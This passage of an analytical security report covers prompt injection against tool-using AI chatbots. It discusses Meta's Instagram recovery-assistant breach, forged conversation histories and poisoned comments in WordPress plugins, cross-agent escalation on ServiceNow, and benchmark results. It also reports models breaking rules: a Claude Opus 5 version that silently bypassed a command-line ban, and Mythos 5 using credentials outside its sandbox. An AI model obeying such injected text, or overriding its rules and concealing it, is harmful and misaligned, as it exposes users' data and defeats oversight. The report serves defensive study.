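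The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the total as 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta explained how it counted in the Nebraska letter, which concerns 37 users in that state. It included people if somebody had reset their password through the support tool, they didn't have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised party had probably entered the account. Owners who were locked out may have made some of these resets, so Meta calls the 37 an upper bound. If it used the same rule everywhere, the 20,225 is an upper bound too.

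Meta gave 20,225 as a maximum, but the newsletter this week in security reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. The wording is partly defensible because Meta's maximum covers only the resets it identified and would not include a takeover it failed to find.

The internal documents contain a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of which were breached. Isaac and Tan don't account for the other 14,000. For some of these, the attacker may have obtained a reset but failed to get past the second login step. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported that this could happen.

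#### Dates and two-factor protection

The Maine entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The entry gives no end date for the breach. Both dates come from Meta, and other reports give different dates for each.

Engadget, citing 404 Media, wrote that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March, when Meta extended the assistant to all accounts. This doesn't prove that anyone exploited the flaw in March, but it suggests that 17 April was the date of the earliest takeover Meta could identify rather than the day hackers learned of the flaw. Isaac and Tan's article gives two dates for the discovery, May in the text and March in a photo caption. The May date can't be right if the takeovers began on 17 April. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May, which may explain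 why the attack became visible to Meta that day.

It is less clear when the exploitation ended. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation, and its spokesman Andy Stone announced on Monday, 1 June, that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which relied on reporting by TechCrunch. These reports don't show that Meta's statement was false, because users may have noticed earlier takeovers late and sellers of stolen names had a reason to boast. But the reports do make 31 May uncertain as an end date.

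Quartz (2026) wrote that attackers could bypass two-factor authentication, but Meta told the regulators that an attacker could log in only if the owner hadn't enabled it. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published a video of the method also said it failed on protected accounts. Meta and the hackers had opposite interests but gave the same answer, so Quartz was probably wrong. Meta's count of 20,225 isn't further evidence, because it excluded accounts with two-factor authentication from the beginning.

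#### The repair

Besides disabling the tool, Meta removed the faulty code path and cancelled all outstanding reset links it had generated. It placed every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told users to choose new passwords through verified channels. The Maine entry dates the user notices 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery. Meta also promised to fix the email address comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

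Other support assistants stayed in service. According to the internal documents, Meta decided to pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all its products running. This is consistent with the letter if that experiment was the faulty route into account recovery, which Meta hasn't confirmed.

### Prompt injection or a missing comparison

Early reports often described the attack as prompt injection, a term Reuters attributed to cybersecurity experts. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, also used it, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. Willison (2026) wrote on the first day that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a function that could complete an account takeover in one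 step.

Meta gave a third description. In its letter to Maine, quoted in *this week in security*, it said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause.

Whether this was prompt injection depends partly on Meta's instructions to its model, which Meta hasn't published. If the model was told to confirm ownership before passing on a new email address, a message that got it to skip that step would count as a very simple direct prompt injection. If the instructions left that check to the recovery code, the model did what Meta had designed it to do, and there was no injection. A video of the chat can't show which happened, because the assistant would agree politely in either case. The video that 404 Media describes shows a short, plain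 request with no apparent trick, which fits both Willison's reading and Meta's.

Meta had an interest in blaming ordinary code, because it was keeping other AI assistants in service and a model that strangers could manipulate would have been more embarrassing. But its explanation also reflected badly on the company, which was admitting to regulators that its recovery system had failed at a basic comparison. The explanation conflicts less with the headlines than it seems to, since the chatbot as a whole did give away the accounts, even if the model inside it made no mistake. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

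Some commentators compared the assistant with human support staff and drew different conclusions. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human employees into giving away accounts. Goldin's point is more useful to a designer. Checking whether two email addresses match takes no judgment, so neither an employee nor a model needs the power to decide it. If the recovery code refuses an address that doesn't match, neither can send the link, even if an attacker persuades them to try.

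Meta's repair supports this view. The only change it promised before the relaunch was to the comparison, and Meta's letter doesn't mention retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. Meta located the faulty check in "the Instagram recovery entry point", which suggests why such gaps appear when a company adds a chatbot to an existing service. A function may be safe behind its old form because the form makes the check, but if the check stays in the form, requests through the chatbot bypass it. AI Engine's first flaw was similar, in that subscribers could send the MCP server commands that WordPress's own editing screens would have blocked. Putting the check in the function covers every route, including any that developers add later.

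The breach is strong evidence that a missing check outside the model can do great damage even when the request is simple. It is weak evidence about how easily attackers can steer models, because this model had no instruction to refuse and passed the request to code that should have rejected it. The figure of 20,225 accounts is a count of probable takeovers, and Meta hasn't published how many requests the assistant received or whether it ever refused one. Measuring how well a model resists manipulation requires cases in which the developer told the model to refuse and somebody counted how often it proposed the call anyway.

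## How messages and page content steer a model into a tool call

A working comparison in Meta's recovery code would have stopped the Instagram takeovers whatever the model did. Without such a check, the outcome depends on whether the model proposes the tool call, which depends on the text it reads. An outsider can supply that text to the magazine's chatbot by asking for what he wants, by rewriting the conversation before his browser sends it back to the server, or by leaving instructions in a comment that the model will read later.

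Model providers label each message that goes into a model. The developer's instructions go in as a system message, the visitor's words as a user message, the model's earlier replies as assistant messages, and tool results as tool messages. (Providers call these labels roles, but they are unrelated to WordPress roles.) Commercial providers now train models to give system messages the most weight and tool messages much less. This training, known as the instruction hierarchy, helps only if each message has the right label.

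### Asking for a staff function

Suppose an anonymous visitor writes that he has been looking forward to the interview with the museum's director, and asks the chatbot to put it online. The model receives his words as a user message, together with the descriptions of all four tools. It finds the draft, page 517, as it did for the visitor who wanted a copy. It then picks the tool whose description fits the request and calls publish_page with page number 517.

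The developer could state in the system prompt that only staff may publish, and the model might then decline. But the visitor can reply that he is the editor, and the model cannot verify this unless the software adds information from the login session. The Instagram hijackers used this approach and, according to Krebs on Security, did little to prepare beyond using a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account owner's usual location.

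Tenable, a security company, demonstrated the same weakness on business records. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the company's researchers built with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code. The agent could create, look up and update reservations in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The researchers gave it restrictive instructions, and it did not list its actions when they simply asked. When they reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, it listed every action.

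Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25. They had chosen an action that returns a single record so that customers could see only one booking at a time, but the agent ran it repeatedly and returned credit card details for each reservation. They also had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The update action was meant to let customers change details such as their travel dates and the number of guests, but it could write to every field, including the price.

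Tenable's demonstration used invented customers and card numbers. The company sells a product for monitoring such agents, and it doesn't name the model or report how often the attacks failed. Neither omission matters much for the price change, because the update action would have accepted a price of $0 from any model. The magazine could have the same problem with edit_page. If the tool can write to every field of a page, a contributor who is allowed to correct the text of her own draft might also get the chatbot to change the draft's status to "published", and the service credential would allow it.

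### Rewriting the conversation

A language model doesn't retain a conversation from one message to the next, so the software has to supply the earlier messages each time. It can store them on a server, or the visitor's browser can keep them and send them back with each new message. Kaya and colleagues found that eight of the 17 plugins they studied use the browser, and that none of the eight checks whether the returned history is genuine.

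A visitor to the magazine can therefore edit the history before it leaves his computer. He might insert an assistant message in which the chatbot appears to confirm that he is an editor, or a system message that appears to give him new permissions. When he repeats his earlier request, the claim that he is staff seems to come from the chatbot or its developer, and the model is more likely to propose publish_page for page 517. Seven of the eight plugins accepted both kinds of forged message, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. The forgery doesn't change his login session, so a dispatcher that looked up the session would still identify him as an anonymous visitor.

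The researchers tested this on live sites by trying to make chatbots reveal their system prompts, which left the sites unchanged. They chose 300 sites at random from those using the most popular plugin, which the study calls P1. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. Together, the methods extracted prompts from 219 chatbots. The experiment confirms that the weakness was present on real sites and that models gave weight to the false labels, although revealing a prompt is different from calling a tool.

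About 8,000 sites in the August 2024 crawl used one of the eight plugins. To choose the plugins, the researchers searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They dropped plugins with fewer than 50 installations, those that didn't use a language model or used one only to write content, those they couldn't run reliably, and those that site owners couldn't customise with their own data, which left seven. They found the ten commercial services through search engines and comparison articles.

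Some of the 8,000 sites had chatbots that didn't work. The hand check found 37 chatbots that appeared on the page but didn't answer, 13 of them because the site had used up its OpenAI quota. Automated checks of three popular plugins found working chatbots on 53%, 76% and 96% of their sites. If 62.5% of the chatbots worked, as in the hand check, an attacker could have used the chatbots on roughly 5,000 of the 8,000 sites.

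### Instructions that wait in a comment

In the earlier example, the search tool fetched readers' comments because the editor asked for a summary of them. A comment can also reach the model when nobody has asked about comments. Many plugins include a scraper, a program that periodically copies the visible text of the site's pages into a store called a knowledge base. When someone asks a question, the software adds stored passages that match it to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

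Suppose the scraper has copied the comment containing the instruction to replace the ticket link. A month later, the editor asks the chatbot what the magazine has published about the museum. The software retrieves a passage from page 482 that includes the comment. The model follows the instruction and makes the same edit_page call as before, although this time the editor only asked a general question.

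A forged history affects only the forger's own conversation, but the comment stays in the knowledge base, where any matching question can retrieve it. Its author needn't be online or know who will ask, and can make retrieval more likely by mentioning a subject people are likely to ask about. Deleting the comment from the page may not be enough, since the stored copy will presumably last until the scraper next runs. Site owners would have trouble finding the cause, because only two of the affected plugins show the retrieved text in their admin logs.

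In local tests, the scrapers of 15 plugins copied outsiders' text along with the site's own text, without distinguishing between them. Only one of the 15 then passed the retrieved text to the model as a tool message, the label that models are trained to give the least authority. Seven passed it as a system message, so with any of them a reader's comment would reach the magazine's model under the same label as the developer's instructions.

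To find out whether real sites were exposed in this way, Kaya and colleagues took a random sample of 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about particular reviews, for example why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, or 13% of the full sample, which is the figure the study reports. The researchers planted no content of their own, so the figure measures exposure rather than successful attacks.

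The researchers consider 13% an underestimate because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The sample is also small, so by the usual statistical margin the true share among such shops could be between about 8% and 21%. The study covers one plugin and one kind of site, so the figure can't be applied directly to magazines, where comments may be more common than on shops.

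Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found people planting instructions of this kind on the open web, including hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Google looked for such instructions in a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

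A visitor's message can also leave lasting text on a site without any tool call, if the software saves what the model writes. Rapid7 (2026) lists such a flaw in BetterDocs, a WordPress plugin for documentation pages. Before version 4.5.5, people who hadn't logged in could have the model write a summary, which the plugin stored and automatically put on the page without removing harmful code. An attacker could use prompt injection to get a script into the summary, and the script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page, including administrators.

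### A support ticket that reached a second agent

AppOmni, a company that secures business software, demonstrated the stored-text route on ServiceNow, which many organisations use to manage support tickets. ServiceNow's Now Assist feature lets a company run several AI agents. If one agent can't finish a task alone, the software looks for another on the same team that can. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join one team and are visible to each other.

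The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read tickets and categorised them, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anybody else's. This user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, using other agents if necessary.

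When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, that agent followed the description and the second agent did the copying. The ordinary user then opened his own ticket and read the restricted text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents out.

This is the unrequested-action case. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, and the administrator was allowed to read one ticket and change the other. On the magazine's site, a contributor could put similar instructions in her own draft. If the editor asked the chatbot to suggest a category for it, the chatbot might copy the unpublished interview into the draft, where the contributor could read it. The first ServiceNow agent also didn't need its own editing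 tool. Removing edit_page from one chatbot does little good if that chatbot can hand the job to another that still has the tool.

AppOmni describes a test on a system that Costello had configured, not an attack on a customer. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025), which reported the finding in November, says attackers can exploit default configurations, but AppOmni says the attack works only if the agents' tools are allowed to run without a person approving each action. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and sells a monitoring product for the same problem.

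### Tools found in use

Sites don't normally reveal which tools their chatbots have, but P1 leaked the names of active tools in the code of its chat frame and sent the arguments and results of tool calls to the visitor's browser. In April 2025, two months after P1 introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with at least one tool switched on, about 2% of the sites using P1 at the time.

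Web search was the most common ready-made tool, available in 43 chatbots, followed by the booking service Calendly in 40 and notifications in the workplace messaging service Slack in 10. Another 42 chatbots had tools written by the site's own developers. The leaked details suggested these tools could look up orders, query databases, recover passwords and generate emails. The researchers didn't try them because a test might have changed a real site, so it is unknown how many of the 42 chatbots could edit or publish pages.

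### Taking over a tool the chatbot is meant to use

The researchers built a simulated chatbot that sold water bottles. It had a notification tool and instructions to post in one Slack channel when a customer mentioned either of two topics. The attacker wanted it to post a malicious link in a different channel, which the whole company could read. A run counted as successful only if the model proposed a call with both the attacker's channel and the attacker's link, so the experiment measured whether the attacker could control the call's arguments.

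A second attack tried to make the chatbot write computer code, a task unrelated to selling bottles. The researchers ran both attacks against three system prompts. The "insecure" prompt set no firm limits on unrelated tasks. The "hardened" prompt told the model not to do anything outside its role, and a stricter version also explicitly forbade coding. The researchers based the first two prompts on templates, each of which they had found in about a third of live chatbots.

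The tests covered eleven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a mini version of each, and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google. Each combination ran ten times. The table gives the average number of successes out of ten across the eleven models.

| System prompt | Coding, ordinary user message | Coding, forged assistant message | Altered tool call, ordinary user message | Altered tool call, forged assistant message |
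|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 1.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Hardened | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Hardened, coding forbidden | 0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Hardening stopped the coding attack when it came in an ordinary message and made it less successful when it came in a forged one. It made no difference to altered tool calls in ordinary messages, and in forged messages their success rate rose. Nearly all of that rise comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the study doesn't explain it. Each model had only ten runs of one attack, so the safer conclusion is that hardening didn't help against altered tool calls.

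Kaya and colleagues conclude that strengthening the system prompt and strengthening the instructions for a tool are largely separate jobs. This is likely because a rule about staying in role stops a sales assistant from writing code but not from sending a notification, which is part of its role. The attacker asked only for different values in that permitted action, and nothing in the hardened prompt addressed those values. A rule telling the magazine's chatbot to discuss only the magazine would fail in the same way, because replacing a link on page 482 is ordinary magazine work.

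The study's best-known result is that forging the history makes unintended behaviour three to eight times more likely. That range fits the coding attack under the insecure prompt, where a forged assistant message raised the average from 1.0 to 5.9. For altered tool calls, the same forgery raised the average by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.9. This factor is smaller largely because the Gemini models already made the attacker's call every time in response to an ordinary message, so it does not indicate a lower risk.

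Ordinary messages almost never led the OpenAI models to call the tool, averaging at most 0.2 successes in ten attempts. The study's text gives a success rate of 20–100% for ordinary messages, depending on the provider, which doesn't match its own figures for OpenAI. When the researchers forged a system message, the OpenAI average rose to between 3.0 and 6.0. They couldn't test this forgery on Anthropic's and Google's models, which don't accept additional system messages mid-conversation.

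The researchers also tested the comment route by putting a fake product comment in the knowledge base that told the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand. A customer then asked an innocent question about the product. When the software added the retrieved text to the system prompt, the attack succeeded on average between 2.8 and 4.1 times in ten. When it supplied the same text as a tool message, the average fell to between 0.6 and 1.3. With the insecure prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 made the attacker's search in nine out of ten runs when the text was in the system prompt and in one out of ten when it was in a tool message. A plugin developer can therefore remove much, but not all, of the risk by supplying retrieved text as a tool message.

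These figures are limited to models from mid-2025 or earlier. For each goal, the researchers wrote five versions of the attack and used the one that worked best in trials. They didn't try more advanced methods, so a determined attacker might do better. The tools sent messages and searched the web, and no run changed a page.

### Repairs and what the vendors did

Keeping the conversation on the server is a straightforward fix for the forged history. A plugin that leaves it in the browser can sign each genuine message with a secret held on the server and reject any message without a valid signature. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of the eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. P1's developer moved the conversation to its own servers by December and adopted stricter prompt templates.

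The maker of P2, the most popular WordPress plugin in the study, replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". P2 still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning when it detects them. The study reports no fix for the other six plugins. In the April 2025 crawl, these seven plugins were on about 5,700 sites.

The researchers wrote a prototype called UGCBuster to identify text written by outsiders. It groups a page's content by its position in the HTML and asks a language model which groups look like user comments, reviews or questions, so that the site owner can keep them out of the knowledge base. Tested on three pages from each of ten real shops, it found the right sections and made one false identification, at a cost of about five cents a page. It would protect the magazine's editor when she asks a general question about the museum, but not when she asks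 for a summary of the comments, since the model then has to read them.

The other prototype uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. It adds general rules, such as ignoring any text meant to change the tool's arguments, and specific ones, such as using only the channel that the developer chose. Attack success fell by 40–75%. If that reduction applied evenly, the success rate of ordinary messages would fall from 3.7 in ten to roughly one or two in ten.

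Neither P1 nor P2 had acted on the problem of scraped comments when the study appeared, and P1's default tool instructions were still insecure. The reviewers who accepted the study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy wrote that it was unclear how well the prototypes would withstand strong adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and rewrites the text to get around it.

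## How far the model's own refusals can be relied on

The plugin study tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and its stricter system prompts did nothing to prevent altered tool calls. Newer models resist manipulation much better. If the magazine's developer chose one of the most resistant models, gave it a firm rule and added a filter, the chatbot would probably refuse most of the attacks described so far. Whether the magazine could rely on those refusals depends on how often they fail and whether they can replace a permission check.

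### Rules, training and classifiers

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "Publish pages only for editors." The model weighs this sentence against all the other text it receives. Such rules can help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September model, describes tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, run with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

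A model can also break a rule when nobody is trying to make it do so. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version of the model whose instructions prohibited fetching web pages through the command line. When the permitted tool couldn't reach a page, the model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, concluded that it didn't apply, and used the command line anyway without telling the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around its classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But a model could bypass the magazine's publishing rule in the same way, for instance by concluding that the rule doesn't apply to a draft that looks finished.

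The developer might try to strengthen the rule by giving editors a password and having the model ask for it. The password would then be in the system prompt, and the plugin study extracted system prompts from 219 live chatbots. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to assume that outsiders can recover a prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

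A model trained on the instruction hierarchy should put the developer's rule above the visitor's claim to be staff, and the editor's request above a comment in a tool result. But the editor and the anonymous visitor both write user messages, so the hierarchy ranks them equally.

Developers also train models on examples of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built for this purpose. The attacker and a set of defending models learn together, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their task. One technique GPT-Red found worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

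Training a model on more examples of attacks doesn't always make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used two attack programs against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks they had chosen as weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but three of the team's four set-ups showed the same pattern.

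A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and to flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products it adds a second classifier, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous. A probe might well catch the comment about the ticket link, because the comment gives orders to AI assistants. Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers can respond by changing the wording, script or language.

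A visitor's polite request to publish page 517 is much harder for a classifier to detect, because the message doesn't look like an attack and produces the same call as an editor's request would. Harmless text can also look suspicious. If the editor asks the chatbot to apply readers' corrections, every useful comment is an instruction to change the page.

### Attempt rates across 27 models

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) is mainly about whether agent frameworks check each tool call, but it also summarises the widest comparison of models, which covers 27. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, hid instructions in content that a model read while working, and worded them as a step the task required. A trial counted as an attempt if the model proposed the unauthorised call or reproduced a planted secret string. The test software prevented any real effect.

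The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for 15 flagships, the developers' most capable models. Two low-cost models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, had rates of 1.000, while the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview had 0.000. Both groups contained models with high rates, so a developer can't judge a model by its price. The magazine still has a reason to choose a cheap model, because it pays for every message a stranger sends.

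Mellafe Zuvic also measured the effect of wording in separate runs. Gemma-3-12b-it never obeyed a crude instruction to take the dangerous action, but it attempted the same action in 57% of trials when the text presented it as part of the task. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A developer who tests a chatbot only with crude attacks could therefore give a nearly perfect score to a model that is easy to manipulate. In Spanish, Latam-GPT's rate instead fell from 24% to 4%. He warns that this may have a technical cause, since he tested a compressed version that couldn't use its normal tool-call format.

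All these figures come from one author's own test set of single-turn scenarios, and they include no confidence intervals for the difference between the two group means. The author also proposes his own control, which gave him a reason to show that models need one. The rates count attempted calls, and a check outside the model could have refused every one of them. The 0.603 rate is therefore not the chance that a cheap chatbot will publish the magazine's draft. The spread from 0.000 to 1.000 is more informative, because sampling error can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

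Single-turn tests leave out visitors who keep talking after a refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attack success rate in longer conversations was higher for Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%, up from 3.6%) but lower for Amazon's Nova Micro (30.9%, down from 64.9%). Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco appears to have tested mainly whether models would produce harmful text, so its percentages don't apply to tool calls, but they do show that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

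### Results from developers and an outside tester

OpenAI tested Astra with attacks generated by GPT-Red. Direct injections succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect ones 0.21%, which suggests that an attacker is now more likely to succeed by planting instructions in a comment than by arguing in the chat window. However, OpenAI had trained Astra with the same approach, so both rates may understate the risk.

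OpenAI and Anthropic also tested models against indirect prompt injections collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The attacks had goals such as stealing or destroying data. They succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases against Astra with its safeguards on, and in 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards. These rates can't be compared directly, because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks that included a later round. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both reports, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

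PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* evaluation is independent of the model developers, though PromptArmor sells AI security and wants to show that attacks still work. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. In the current ranking, success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. Astra had a lower rate than Opus 5 here, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

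| Model | Test | Added safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | on | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | off | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | coding, 40 scenarios | off | 200 per scenario | 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | coding, 40 scenarios | probes | 200 per scenario | 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | web browser, 129 scenarios | off | 10 per scenario | 11 scenarios |
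| Claude Opus 5 | web browser, 129 scenarios | probes and tool-call classifier | 10 per scenario | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, office tasks | not stated | k = 5 | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor, office tasks | not stated | k = 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |

The Anthropic rows are for the model with extended thinking, where it writes out its reasoning before acting. In PromptArmor's rows, k = 5 presumably means five runs of each case.

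The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result, zero vulnerable scenarios out of 129, applies only with both safeguards on. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, the result would be compatible with a true vulnerable share of up to about 2.3%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

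None of these tests used a website chatbot with a publishing tool. The closest case is a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs built. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red, after practising in a simulation, got the live agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Changing a price is much like changing the text of a page. The cancelled order resembles the escalation case if customers had no right to cancel each other's orders.

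### What happens over many attempts

A public chatbot lets people try repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model refuses 99% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% by the 69th try. Even at the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI measured for indirect injections, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is about 34%.

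The formula can overstate the chance of success because real tries are rarely independent. Suppose an attack works every time on one page in a hundred and never on the others. The average success rate is 1%, but even 200 tries on a randomly chosen page have only a 1% chance of producing at least one success. Rewording a trick that the model detects has a similar effect, because later tries add little to the first one's chance of success.

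Anthropic's coding test shows this pattern. Across all attempts, 0.56% succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every try independent, 200 tries would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. VentureBeat reports a similar result for the older Claude Opus 4.6, in tests where it controlled a computer through the screen. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the same assumptions predict near-certain success after 200 tries, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Attacks on the remaining scenarios failed every time, but this gives the magazine little reassurance because it can't tell whether its own set-up is one of the weak ones.

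The formula can also give too low an answer. Attackers who revise their text after each failure generally do better than a fixed set of attacks would suggest, and their chance of success rises as they go. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse it on other sites with the same chatbot.

Anthropic points out that its test attackers could practise on the exact scenarios without interruption, which real attackers usually can't. On the magazine's site, though, a visitor can practise on the real chatbot until someone notices or the software limits his messages. The commenter doesn't need to send any messages, because every question that retrieves his text repeats the attack.

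### The case for relying on the model

Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Later models also stay within their limits better when nobody is attacking them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

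A model can also consider context that a fixed rule misses. A ban on all edits after the chatbot has read comments would protect the ticket link, but it would also block an editor who wants to apply a reader's correction. A good model can often tell the editor's request from an attempt to change the link, because it can read both the editor's message and the comment.

Zorz's article describes researchers who trained models to check, before each action, whether it serves what the user asked for. After this training, standard injection attacks succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%.

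On this view, the magazine should pay for one of the best models and accept a small remaining risk, as it does with human staff, who can also misread an instruction or fall for a fake email. The view is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and it will become more attractive if failure rates keep falling.

### What a perfectly obedient model still wouldn't know

Better training won't enable a model to tell whether someone who claims to be an editor is telling the truth. Even a model that always obeyed the rule that only editors may publish would therefore have to refuse everyone, including real editors, or believe everyone.

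With each message, the software could look up the user's role in the login session and add it to the system prompt, for example by stating that the current user is an anonymous visitor. A perfectly obedient model would then refuse to publish page 517. But the model would only be comparing the role supplied by the session with a rule, which ordinary code can do without error.

The line would also have to contain more than a role. A contributor may copy only her own drafts, so the model would also need the owner of every page that the search returns. Permissions can also change during a conversation, such as when an administrator removes someone's account. And in a plugin that accepts forged system messages, a visitor could send a false line, and even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would act on it.

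Mellafe Zuvic adds the stricter condition that no part of the permission policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Suppose a developer has the model work out a visitor's role from the conversation and then has code check that role before each call. The visitor could pass the check by persuading the model that he is an editor.

The argument against relying on the model's refusals is strong when a user requests a change they aren't authorised to make. It is much weaker when an editor has permission to make a change but may not have requested it, such as a new ticket link. The model's judgment is most useful here, because it can read the conversation to see whether she asked for the link, while a permission check would allow the change either way.

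### The model as an added layer

Some harm doesn't involve a tool call, so a permission check on tools can't prevent it. For example, a comment might get the chatbot to give readers a wrong opening date unless the model ignores the comment. A model that ignores such comments also proposes fewer malicious tool calls, so if the magazine asks editors to approve each edit, they will see fewer malicious requests that they might approve by accident.

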